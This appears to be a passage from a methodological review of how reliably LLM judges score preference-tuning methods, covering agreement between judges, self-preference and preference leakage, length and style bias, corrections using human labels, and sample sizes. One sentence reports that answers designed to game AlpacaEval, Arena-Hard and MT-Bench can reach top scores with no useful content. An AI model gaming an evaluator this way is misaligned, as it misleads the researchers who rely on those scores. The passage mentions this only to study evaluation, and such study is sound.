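Mahadik and colleagues scored their chat benchmarks twice, once with Qwen3-Next-80B and once with Gemma 4 31B. They gave both judges the same answers and instructions. The table gives the rank correlation between the judges' orderings of the nine combinations of β and learning rate. The Elo row is based on comparisons with other models' answers from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena).

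| Benchmark | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | −0.17 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Elo | −0.73 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Average of the four | −0.27 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

For models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, the judges agree closely on the average of the four benchmarks but less on single benchmarks. With nine settings, a correlation must be roughly 0.7 to rule out chance, and three of the single-benchmark correlations for the two largest models are below that. Averaging probably cancels some of each judge's quirks, but papers on small recipe changes usually report each benchmark separately.

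Even a correlation of 0.98 leaves room for a disagreement. For nine settings without ties, the rank correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{\sum d^2}{120}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a setting's two ranks. Swapping two neighbours makes the sum 2 and the correlation 0.983. So for the 4-billion-parameter model, the judges agreed on 35 of the 36 pairs of settings and named different winners for one pair of neighbours. A tweak and its baseline are usually neighbours too.

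Mahadik and colleagues suggest that the judges disagreed at 0.6 billion parameters because the smallest model's answers were too alike to tell apart. They also point out that two judges can share a bias, and comparing them would not reveal it.

### Four judges on ten models

Ayyagari compared judges using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On AlpacaEval 2, τ ranged from 0.87 to 0.96, so any two judges disagreed on the order of one to three of the 45 pairs of models. On Arena-Hard, τ ranged from 0.42 to 0.87. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest value, disagreeing on 13 pairs, and with only ten models, that much agreement could occur by chance (p = 0.11).

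A length cap cut short about 13% of the Arena-Hard answers. Judges may treat unfinished answers differently, so the Arena-Hard figures could be too high or too low.

Ayyagari also listed 15 model orderings that one would expect to hold, mostly because a company sells one model as better than another or because one is newer. With Gemini as the judge, 12 of them held in all ten runs. Only eight held in every run with every judge used to test them.

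This overstates how much the judges disagreed. One of the four lost orderings, Claude Opus 4.5 over Claude Haiku 4.5, failed because Sonnet 4.5 reversed it in one run out of ten. The other three are real disagreements: Gemini 2.5 Flash against Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.5 against Opus 4.1, and Gemini 2.5 Pro against Qwen3-235B. If each judge's winner is the model it ranked higher in most runs, ten of the 15 orderings hold under every judge. Some failures may not be judging errors, since a newer model isn't always better on a given set of prompts.

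The judges differed most in their absolute grades. On MT-Bench, Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answers an average grade of 7.64 out of 10, while Gemini gave them 9.58. Selective DPO's reported gains on that benchmark were 0.1 and 0.3. If researchers copy a baseline's grade from a paper that used another judge, the change of judge alone could produce a gap much larger than those gains.

### A close pair under three judges

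In May 2026, Yorke tried two other judges in place of GPT-4.1 on the closely matched pair from the previous section, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, and kept the default instructions. Cohen's κ measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| New judge | Change in GPT-4.1 mini's score | Prompts with a different outcome | Prompts that switched winner | κ with GPT-4.1 |
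|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.18 points | 38.3% | 7.9% | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.97 points lower | 35.0% | 8.5% | 0.55 |

Rerunning GPT-4.1 would also have changed some of these outcomes. Subtracting the rate of changed outcomes in an unchanged repeat leaves 19.0 of Gemini's 38.3 percentage points. Two runs of GPT-4.1 agreed at a κ of 0.76, which is higher than the agreement between GPT-4.1 and the different judges.

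The direction of judges' disagreements can affect a win rate more than their number. Claude agreed with GPT-4.1 on more prompts than Gemini did, but switching the judge from GPT-4.1 to Claude changed GPT-4.1 mini's score about 20 times as much as switching to Gemini. Claude's disagreements mostly went against GPT-4.1 mini, while Gemini's went in both directions and almost cancelled out. In the October runs, GPT-4.1 gave GPT-4.1 mini an average score of 53.5, so a drop of 4 points would put o3-mini narrowly ahead.

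Yorke ran each replacement once, with different software and settings for each provider, so the judge model may not explain the whole change. An unfinished run with Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests that two judges from one family can also differ. On 123 shared prompts, Pro lowered the score by 2.3 points and Flash raised it by 0.1. On the programming task where GPT-4.1 had once favoured broken code, Claude and Gemini Flash preferred the working code.

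### Why judges can agree on a grid and disagree on a gain

These results are consistent once we account for the spread of the models. Suppose a judge's win rate for a model is the rate people would give it plus a deviation due to the judge's preferences. Suppose also that these deviations are independent between judges and between models, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

If the true win rates of nine settings have a standard deviation of 6 points, the scores from two such judges will have a correlation of about

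$$\frac{6^2}{6^2+1.5^2}=0.94$$

If the true win rates have a standard deviation of only 1 point, the correlation falls to 0.31, even though the judges are just as accurate.

The next table uses the same two judges to compare a tweak with its baseline.

| True gap | Chance that one judge names the better model | Chance that the judges name different winners |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 59% | 48% |
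| 1 point | 68% | 43% |
| 2 points | 83% | 29% |
| 5 points | 99% | 2% |
| 10 points | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

Two judges whose scores correlate at 0.94 over a wide grid can still name different winners 29% of the time when the gain is 2 points. Mahadik and colleagues found close agreement between judges, but their settings differed widely in quality, so this doesn't show that judges would agree on a gain that small. For the 4-billion-parameter model, a slightly larger grid containing the same nine settings spanned 295 Elo points. Ayyagari's results also fit the explanation that judges agree less when settings are close in quality, although the cut-off answers may have contributed. With Gemini as the judge, six of the nine pairs of neighbours on Arena-Hard were too close to separate statistically, compared with four on AlpacaEval 2, where the judges agreed more.

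The example may be too pessimistic for many tweaks. A tweaked model and its baseline often write in similar styles, so a judge's preferences will raise or lower both scores. If the two models share 80% of the variance in a judge's deviations, the chance that judges pick different winners at a 2-point gap falls from 29% to about 3%. This reduction doesn't apply to a tweak that makes answers longer or changes their format.

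RainbowPO provides a more direct test because two judges scored the same outputs. Under the second judge, RainbowPO still beat tuned DPO, but its large lead shrank by about half, and the small effect of the mixed reference changed sign.

### When one model family labels the data and judges the result

Ayyagari found a possible case of self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only judge that ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard, while all three Claude judges ranked Qwen higher. The unfinished answers could also explain this.

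In preference tuning, the tested model is rarely the judge itself, but it may have learned from data written by the judge or a related model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied how this can inflate a score in *Preference Leakage*. The model that wrote the training data and the judge can be the same model, one can have learned from the other, or both can belong to the same family. They argue that the problem is common on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard because researchers rely on GPT-4 both to write training data and to judge the results.

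GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B were then fine-tuned on each set of answers, and the three source models judged the fine-tuned models against one another.

The preference leakage score measures how much each judge favours its own student. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student 60% of the time when GPT-4o is the judge, but only 40% of the time when Gemini is. Its average win rate is 50%, and the rate from its own judge is 10 points higher, or 20% in relative terms. The same is true of Gemini's student, so the score for the pair is 20%. In a symmetrical case like this, a score of 20% means that changing the judge moves the win rate by 20 points.

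| Source models, also the judges | Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen-2.5-14B, Arena-Hard | Qwen-2.5-14B, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

Every large score involves Gemini. The low scores for GPT-4o and Llama don't show that those judges are fair, because the measure only detects differences between two judges, and these two may have similar preferences. The experiment also had no human labels, so the scores can't show which judge is right.

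Li and colleagues found that the bias grew with the share of the training data that came from the related model, and was strongest on subjective questions. The smallest students showed the most bias. They attribute this to small models mainly picking up repeated surface features such as format.

The main experiment used supervised fine-tuning on whole answers. Preference labels carry less of a model's style, since they only mark which of two existing answers is better, so the table can't be used to estimate the effect on a DPO win rate. The effect could still occur with DPO, because GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback and AlpacaEval's default judge comes from the same model family.

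Researchers could measure how much a tweak's gain depends on the labeller and judge coming from the same model family. They would have two families label the same pairs, train models with and without the tweak on each set of labels, and have both families judge all the results. If the tweak gained 4 points when the labeller and judge came from the same family and 2.5 points when they didn't, 1.5 points of the gain would depend on the match.

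### How often judges agree with people

Lushtaku and colleagues compared judges with votes by LMArena users, using English prompts and the 20 models that appeared most often. For judges that are ordinary language models given instructions, κ (agreement corrected for chance) ranged from 0.11 to 0.17. If the votes split evenly between two outcomes, these judges would agree with users on about 56% to 59% of comparisons. A small GPT-5.4 model using AlpacaEval's instructions scored 0.11, and Gemini 3.1 Flash using Arena-Hard's scored 0.16. Skywork-Critic-70B, which was trained specifically for judging, scored lower, at 0.08.

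When the researchers judged 200 French and English prompts themselves, they agreed with the original votes only slightly more than the judges did, with a κ of 0.2. The paper says the judges did better than this, although every value in its table is lower. With 200 prompts, the 95% interval is roughly 0.06 to 0.34, which is too wide to show whether people or judges agree more with the users. The prompts also differed from those the judges saw. Part of the low agreement comes from the votes themselves, because a single person's vote is a noisy standard.

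These κ values imply much less agreement than Zheng and colleagues found between GPT-4 and people in 2023. The 20 models here are strong and similar in quality, and agreement in the earlier experiment also fell to about 70% for closely matched models.

Weak agreement on single prompts can still produce a useful ranking, because random errors cancel over many comparisons. The instructed judges' rankings of the 20 models correlated with the human ranking at 0.67 to 0.78, though the intervals were wide. The interval for Gemma 4 31B, for example, ran from 0.36 to 0.91.

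The same judge estimated each model's Elo rating with an average error of 54 points. A model 54 points ahead of another would win about 58% of comparisons, whereas a tweak that wins 52% is only 14 points ahead. The error should be smaller for the difference between two similar models, but nobody has shown that it is small enough to confirm a 14-point lead.

### Correcting a win rate with human labels

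Researchers can estimate a judge's errors by having people label a small share of the comparisons. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), the correction uses two rates. One is the share of human-labelled wins that the judge also calls wins, $q_1$, and the other is the share of human-labelled losses that it also calls losses, $q_0$. If the judge reports a win rate of $p$, the corrected rate is

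$$\hat\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

For a judge with $q_1=0.9$ and $q_0=0.7$, the correction changes a reported win rate of 60% to 50%. This judge overstates win rates below 75% and understates those above it. It also shrinks differences, so a true gain of 2 points appears as 1.2.

A tweak can change the judge's error rates. Suppose people would give the tweaked model and its baseline a win rate of 50% each. The judge correctly counts 90% of the real wins for both models, but it also counts 30% of the baseline's losses as wins and 34% of the tweaked model's, because the tweaked model has learned a style that the judge favours. The measured win rates are then 60% and 62%. If researchers correct both figures with the baseline's error rates, the false gain grows from 2 points to 3.3. Researchers therefore need a separate human-labelled sample for each model.

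The corrected win rate can also be less precise than one based on human labels alone. Suppose people label 200 comparisons, half of them wins, and the judge has the error rates above. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the corrected win rate has a 95% interval of about plus or minus 9 points. The human win rate from 200 random comparisons, without the judge, has an interval of plus or minus 7 points.

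Lee and colleagues worked out that when two models are evenly matched, a judge that is equally accurate on wins and losses helps only if it agrees with people at least 85% of the time. The requirement is stricter when one model is well ahead. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met it, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, so whether a judge helps depends on the prompts as well as the judge.

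They also tried the correction on six older models from Chatbot Arena, using 10% of the human votes to estimate the judge's errors. It brought the average bias close to zero for all six, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, far too wide to judge a typical tweak.

An alternative called prediction-powered inference starts with the judge's average result on all prompts, then adds the average difference between people's results and the judge's on the labelled ones. Suppose the judge reports a 3-point gain on all 805 AlpacaEval prompts, but on the labelled prompts it finds a gain of 3.5 points and people find 1.5. The difference is −2 points, so the corrected gain is 1 point. Lee and colleagues show that this method is biased if people's win rate on the labelled sample differs systematically from their rate on the full test. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the labelled prompts at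 random from the benchmark.

This method can give an unreliable judge less weight. With the best weight and plenty of judge verdicts, the variance of its estimate is $1-r^2$ times that of a human-only estimate, where $r$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends using a judge only if $r^2$ is at least 0.4 and regards a judge with $r^2$ below 0.2 as too poor to use.

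It takes about 2,400 human comparisons to estimate a direct win rate between a tweak and its baseline to within 2 points. A judge with an $r^2$ of 0.4 would reduce that to about 1,440. A κ of 0.17 corresponds to an $r^2$ of about 0.03, which would save about 70 comparisons. Collecting several votes per prompt would reduce the noise in the human labels and probably raise the correlation, but each label would cost more.

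The correction is still needed when a judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations, tests on uncorrected judge scores produced too many false positives, and for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because even a small constant bias looks statistically significant when the judge has little random error.

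### If the original judge is gone

Lushtaku and colleagues list gpt-4-1106-preview, an early version of GPT-4 Turbo, as the original judge for both AlpacaEval 2 and the first Arena-Hard. They note that OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o, which they describe elsewhere in the paper as the judge for those benchmarks. GPT-4o is a different model, so its retirement doesn't affect whether the original judge is still available. Anyone repeating an old result would have to check OpenAI's list of retired models for the exact name, gpt-4-1106-preview.

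Ayyagari had planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro as judges, but the cloud platform withdrew the older one during the study. A judge can also be updated without a change of name. Yorke's May and August runs used a model name that was not tied to a fixed version, so an update may explain part of the difference between their results.

Even without the original judge, researchers can test whether the gain holds under a new one. The benchmarks supply the comparison model's answers, so researchers need only those of the tweaked model and its baseline. If the original team saved these, a new judge can score them. If the team released only the trained models, others can generate new answers, which adds some sampling noise. If it released neither, they have to retrain both models, and a different result could then come from the training seed rather than the judge.

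If a new judge scored only the tweaked model, comparing that score with the baseline's old one would mix the tweak's gain with the difference between the judges. Gemma 4 31B, whose weights anyone can download and keep, tied for the highest agreement with people in Lushtaku and colleagues' comparison and cost $0.25 per thousand verdicts. At that price, rescoring both models on all 805 AlpacaEval prompts, in both answer orders, would cost about 80 cents.

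## Does the gain remain when answer length and style are held equal?

A judge that favours long answers will give credit to any tweak that makes a model write more. Dubois and colleagues measured how large this effect can be without training anything, by telling GPT-4 Turbo to answer AlpacaEval's prompts in as much detail as possible and having the judge compare the results with the model's ordinary answers. Asking for detail raised the raw win rate from 50.0% to 64.3%, and asking for concise answers instead lowered it to 22.9%, changes that few tweaks to preference tuning match.

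### How preference tuning can lengthen answers

The preference pairs are one cause. Chosen answers tend to be longer than rejected ones, so a model can lower its loss partly by learning to write more. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that the DPO loss adds a second cause. (This is not the Lu who led the work on DiscoPOP.) The log ratio of an answer is a sum over its tokens:

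$$\Delta_w=\sum_{t=1}^{T_w}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w^t\mid x,\,y_w^{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w^t\mid x,\,y_w^{<t})}$$

Here $T_w$ is the number of tokens in the chosen answer, $y_w^t$ is its $t$-th token and $y_w^{<t}$ is everything before that token.

Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every token by 0.02 in the chosen answer and by 0.01 in the rejected one. If both answers have 200 tokens, the log ratios are 4 and 2, a difference of 2. If the chosen answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one 100, the difference is 5. If those lengths are swapped, the difference is −1, so DPO treats the pair as wrongly ordered even though each token's log-probability rose more in the chosen answer.

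Lu and colleagues conclude that DPO overrates long chosen answers and neglects short good ones, but this holds only while the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers rise. If one answer has 300 tokens and the other has 100, and training lowers the log-probability of each token by 0.01 in the chosen answer and 0.02 in the rejected one, the chosen answer's margin is −1 when it is the long one and 5 when it is the short one. DPO's loss depends on length because it sums over tokens, but which answers benefit depends on whether training is raising or lowering their probabilities.

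Their remedy, SamPO, counts the same number of tokens from each answer. If one answer has 300 tokens and the other has 100, SamPO draws 100 at random from the longer one. In the first example, the difference is then about 1, whichever answer is longer.

To test this, the team took two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The chosen answer was always longer in one set and always shorter in the other. They trained a 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model on each set and averaged its accuracy on five benchmarks that need no judge. The SFT model scored 49.7% before this training. DPO reached 51.0% with the first set but fell to 40.6% with the second, and its score on an instruction-following test dropped from 37% to 6%. SamPO, trained on the second set, scored 49.7%. Because DPO and SamPO used the same pairs, the recovery must come from the change to the loss, unless one of these single runs was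 unusually lucky or unlucky.

### What the length-controlled win rate calculates

AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length after judging. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts on each model. In slightly simplified notation, the predicted chance of winning on prompt $x$ is

$$q_x=\sigma\Big(a+b\,\tanh\frac{L_x-L_x^{0}}{s}+c\,d_x\Big)$$

The term $a$ is the model's general strength relative to the comparison model. $L_x$ and $L_x^0$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between them, and $b$ is how strongly length predicts the verdict. The function tanh levels off, so an extremely long answer gets little more credit than a long one. The last term adjusts for the prompt's difficulty, $d_x$, which comes from a joint fit to all the models on the leaderboard. Setting the length difference to zero gives

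$$\text{length-controlled win rate}=100\cdot\frac{1}{805}\sum_x\sigma(a+c\,d_x)$$

On a prompt with $d_x=0$, plain DPO has $a=-0.40$ and its answer is as long as the comparison model's, so its chance of winning is 40.1%. The tweaked model has $a=-0.32$ and $b=0.3$, and its answer is one standard deviation longer, so its predicted chance is $\sigma(-0.32+0.3\times0.76)$, or 47.7%. Removing the length term lowers that to 42.1%, which reduces the gain over plain DPO from 7.6 points to about 2.

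The regression can't separate a judge's preference for longer answers from quality that comes with length. If a model writes more on subjects where it is more accurate, the adjustment may remove some of the credit for that accuracy. The regression also extrapolates when nearly all of a model's answers are longer than the comparison model's, because few verdicts compare answers of similar length. And because the regression fits a separate $b$ for each model, a tweak and its baseline can receive different corrections.

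Adjusting for length does not remove the whole effect of asking for detail. GPT-4 Turbo's length-controlled win rate still rose from 50.0% to 51.6%, and Claude 2.1's from 25.3% to 30.3%. Some of this gain may be real, since asking for detail can produce a more useful answer.

The regression does not include lists, headings, tone or a judge's preference for its own writing. Dubois and colleagues point out that researchers could add other features to it.

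### SimPO, SamPO and credit for brevity

SimPO's loss reduces length bias by dividing each answer's log-probability by its length. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found in *SimPO* that without this division, Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, below DPO's 15.1%, and the model wrote long, repetitive answers. DPO is already partly protected because dividing by the reference model's probability cancels some of the effect of length.

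The next table gives each method's lead over DPO in points, with the change in average answer length where the papers give one.

| Source | Tweak and model | Raw lead | Length-controlled lead | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | SimPO, Mistral-7B | 8.3 | 6.4 | – |
| Meng and colleagues | SimPO, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 9.9 | 5.3 | – |
| Meng and colleagues | SimPO, Llama-3-8B | 4.8 | 3.8 | – |
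| Meng and colleagues | SimPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2.6 | 4.4 | −1% |
| Lu and colleagues | SamPO, Tulu 2 13B | 1.1 | 2.6 | −9% |
| Lu and colleagues | SamPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5.6 | 8.8 | −11% |
| Lu and colleagues | SimPO, Tulu 2 13B | −5.5 | −7.2 | −10% |
| Lu and colleagues | SimPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.5 | 8.1 | −11% |
| Zhao and colleagues | SimPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, both tuned | 0.6 | 4.7 | −19% |

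All four of SimPO's original gains remained positive under length control. SimPO did badly when Lu and colleagues retested it on Tulu 2, but they used nearly the same settings for every method, which may not have suited SimPO. The shared settings may also exaggerate SamPO's advantage. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, their DPO run improved the starting model by less than a point on either measure, so SamPO had a weak baseline to beat.

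In the last row, SimPO barely wins more comparisons than DPO, and most of its length-controlled lead comes from the adjustment for its shorter answers. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, SimPO led by only 0.8 points with length control and trailed by 1.7 points in raw win rate. Similarly, the 2.4-point gain over DPO from length division alone, described earlier, shrinks to 0.1 points in raw win rate. The adjustment isn't necessarily an error, since readers benefit from getting the same help in fewer words. But it depends on how well the regression estimates the value of length, which readers can't judge from a paper that reports only the length-controlled figure.

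Preference tuning can also make answers too short. When Lu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with SimPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, its answers averaged 15 tokens. One was just "Sure!", where the dataset's preferred answer offered to supply the links. GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's answers to the SFT model's answers 79% of the time. On summaries of Reddit posts, where SimPO's answers were again the shortest, its win rate was only 33%. So even a single judge doesn't favour longer text on every task.

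### Two length checks on the same verdicts

Ayyagari ranked models by raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then checked the rankings with two length adjustments. The first kept only prompts where a model's answer was within 25% of the length of the comparison model's answer. The second fitted a logistic curve for each model to estimate its win rate when the two answers were equally long.

Two of the expected orderings had failed under every judge tested on that benchmark. In one, the judges preferred Qwen3-Next-80B to the larger Qwen3-235B. The smaller model also wrote longer answers, so length bias was an obvious possible explanation, but all three judges still preferred it under both adjustments. In the other, the judges preferred Qwen3-235B to Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers were about 43% shorter. After adjustment, the winner depended on the judge and on which adjustment was used. For example,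 Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both preferred Opus on the prompts where the answers were similar in length.

The choice of adjustment also affected one of the disagreements between judges described earlier. Claude Haiku 4.5 had ranked Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite above Flash, and it still did on the length-matched prompts, but the logistic adjustment put Flash narrowly ahead.

Neither method is clearly better. Matching needs no assumption about the shape of the length effect, but it discards prompts and may keep different ones for each model. The regression uses every prompt but relies on the assumed length curve being right. If a tweak still shows a gain under both methods, length is a much less likely explanation.

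### Style that length control leaves in

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked judges on Arena-Hard for an overall verdict and separate scores for style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness. Across the tested models, the overall score correlated at 0.999 with style and 0.88 with correctness. The same judge gave all the scores, so its overall impression may have shaped the style score, which makes the correlation weaker evidence that style drove the verdict.

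Their second experiment is more convincing because it changed the answers. They altered one important fact in each of a model's responses, and separately had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the originals in other styles without changing the facts. They kept the judge's instructions fixed and measured how much of the original score each version lost.

| Change to the answers | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|
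| Blander, more repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

A score of 40 would fall to about 35 with the factual errors and below 2 with the sarcasm. The comparison isn't quite even, because one wrong fact may occupy a single sentence while sarcasm affects the whole answer. The judge in this test was GPT-4o-mini, and stronger judges may catch more errors. Even so, when an important error in every answer lowers the score by only 13%, a higher score can't establish that a tweak made answers more correct.

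*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that answers deliberately designed to game the benchmark can reach top scores on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench with no useful content, and that length control doesn't prevent this. A high score is therefore not proof of quality, though the result doesn't show that ordinary preference tuning produces such answers.

Arena-Hard's style control extends the regression idea to formatting. It fits the verdicts with terms for length and for Markdown features such as headings and lists, then estimates each model's strength with those effects removed. Yorke notes that the documentation for the second version now lists Gemini 2.5 with style control as the official configuration. The adjustment should discount the gain from a tweak that mainly teaches a model to add headings. It won't adjust for a more confident or polite tone, because the regression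 has no terms for tone.

It isn't always possible to tell whether style caused a change in verdicts. Yorke ran ten tests involving answer length and Markdown density. None was significant after correction for multiple tests, but Yorke notes that this doesn't rule style out.

### Are newer judges less affected?

The recent evidence is mixed, partly because researchers measure length bias in different ways. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on MT-Bench by correlating the difference in length between two answers with each judge's verdict. Every correlation was about 0.01 or lower, and they conclude that the bias has become much smaller since 2023. But the correlations for the 2024 judges in their table, including GPT-4o, are also close to zero, so the table doesn't show a decline. A simple correlation can also miss the bias if the longer answers in the sample happen to be worse.

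*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested how altering an answer's length affects judges' preferences. Two Gemini judges and a Llama judge preferred padded answers, with bias scores of 0.24 to 0.44. Claude leaned towards the shorter version (−0.12), and GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04). When the shorter answer had been cut off, all the judges usually preferred the complete one. A recipe change that adds filler could therefore raise a model's score with a Gemini judge but lower it with Claude.

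*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found a bias related to answer length in all five of the 2026 language-model judges it tested, although their bias towards one answer position had almost disappeared. Choosing a newer judge therefore doesn't remove the need to check for length effects, and using two judges with opposite length biases would be a better check.

### People like longer answers too

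The original AlpacaEval left length uncorrected because people's preferences were similar to the judge's in the data its designers examined. If people also prefer fuller answers, the judge's error is only the part of its preference that they don't share. Suppose extra length adds 5 points to a win rate when the judge compares the answers, but would add 2 if people did. The raw score is then 3 points too high, and a correction that removes all 5 makes it 2 points too low.

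Dubois and colleagues give some reason to think judges reward length more than people do. Across 38 models, controlling for length raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena votes from 0.94 to 0.98. The p-value for the improvement is 0.07, so the evidence is suggestive. The models also differ widely, so the result is weak evidence on whether the correction is the right size for comparing a tweaked recipe with its baseline.

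One of SimPO's results suggests that judges and people can still disagree widely after length is controlled. Meng and colleagues' SimPO-trained Gemma-2-9B-it reached a length-controlled win rate of 72.4%, far above the 55.0% of an April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, but Chatbot Arena's voters ranked it 25th. It still improved on its rank of 36th before SimPO, though the Arena result doesn't include a DPO version for comparison.

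Lu and colleagues compared SamPO directly with DPO by training a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with each method and having a team of 30 annotators mark the answers as acceptable or incorrect. On logical reasoning, 83.6% of SamPO's answers were acceptable, against 73.3% of DPO's. On role-play, the figures were 63.6% and 57.4%. With at least 500 test cases per task, the choice of cases could explain SamPO's 2.2-point gain on reading comprehension, but not its 10.3-point gain on reasoning.

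To test a new tweak, people could compare its answers with plain DPO's on a random sample of prompts, first as written and then after an editor has given both a similar length and format without changing their content. If people prefer the tweak's answers only in the first comparison, its benefit lies in presentation. If the judge prefers them but people don't in either comparison, the gain is probably due to the judge's error.

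## Does the gain carry to other prompts and other benchmarks?

A win rate on AlpacaEval 2 describes a model's answers to 805 prompts. Another 805 prompts of the same kind would give a slightly different figure, and prompts of another kind, such as mathematics problems, might give a very different one. Researchers can estimate how much a gain would vary across similar prompts from the scores they already have, but they have to run other benchmarks to learn whether it extends to other kinds of prompt.

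### How many prompts a 1-point gain needs

If every prompt counts as a win or a loss, a win rate $p$ on $N$ prompts has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. For a win rate of 40% on 805 prompts, the standard error is 1.7 points, so the 95% interval is about plus or minus 3.4 points.

A tweaked model and its baseline answer the same prompts, which usually makes the difference between them more precise than two unrelated win rates would. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, sets out the calculation. Subtract the baseline's score from the tweaked model's score on each prompt, and call the standard deviation of these differences $\sigma_D$. The standard error of the gain is then $\sigma_D/\sqrt N$, where

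$$\sigma_D^2=\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

Here $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are the standard deviations of the two models' scores, and $\rho$ is the correlation between those scores across prompts. With both win rates near 40%, $\sigma_D$ is 0.69 if the scores are uncorrelated. It falls to 0.49 if $\rho$ is 0.5, because the two models then tend to win on the same prompts.

A correlation of about 0.5 seems typical. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the difference in their scores is usually close to $p(1-p)$, as $\rho=0.5$ would give. (This is not the Wang who led the work on training schedules.) Kotawala's reanalysis of 40 pairs from a public leaderboard implies a median correlation of about 0.53. Most of this evidence comes from tests with a correct answer, so the correlation could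 be different when a judge evaluates the answers.

The number of prompts needed to detect a true gain of $\Delta$ is

$$N=\left(\frac{(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma_D}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

The two constants correspond to the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detection. With $\sigma_D=0.49$, detecting a 1-point gain takes about 19,000 prompts, more than 20 times as many as AlpacaEval has.

| True gain | Prompts needed if $\sigma_D$ is 0.49 | Prompts needed if $\sigma_D$ is 0.35 |
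|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 18,800 | 9,600 |
| 2 points | 4,700 | 2,400 |
| 3 points | 2,100 | 1,100 |
| 5 points | 750 | 380 |

At the larger standard deviation, the smallest gain that can be reliably detected is 4.8 points with AlpacaEval's 805 prompts and 6.1 points with the 500 prompts in the first Arena-Hard. These figures account only for the choice of prompts, and differences between training seeds make them larger.

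A smaller gain can still be statistically significant, but the chance of that is below half when the true gain is under about 3.4 points on AlpacaEval or 4.3 on Arena-Hard. Kotawala gives a borderline example from HellaSwag, a commonsense reasoning benchmark with 10,042 questions. Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B differ by 0.46 points on it, and one standard significance test gives a p-value of 0.049 while another gives 0.054. HellaSwag has only about half the questions needed to detect a gap of that size reliably.

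Graded verdicts can lower the number of prompts needed, because the probabilities that AlpacaEval records vary less than outright wins and losses. In the comparison of eight loss functions by Gorbatovski and colleagues, the standard errors of the raw win rates imply a variance between a quarter and a third lower than all-or-nothing verdicts would give. If the variance of the differences between models shrinks in proportion, detecting a 1-point gain takes roughly 13,000 to 14,000 prompts instead of 19,000. But grading can also shrink the measured gain, so it helps only if it reduces the noise by more than it reduces the gain. For example, if the judge's probability rises from 0.45 to 0.55 on a prompt where an outright verdict would have changed from a loss to a win, the measured improvement is 0.1 instead of 1.

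Some standard sample-size calculators give the number for each of two independent groups. Researchers who multiply that number by $1-\rho$ to correct for shared prompts can end up with about half the prompts they need. For win rates of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, Kotawala shows that this method gives 515 prompts when the correct number is 1,028.

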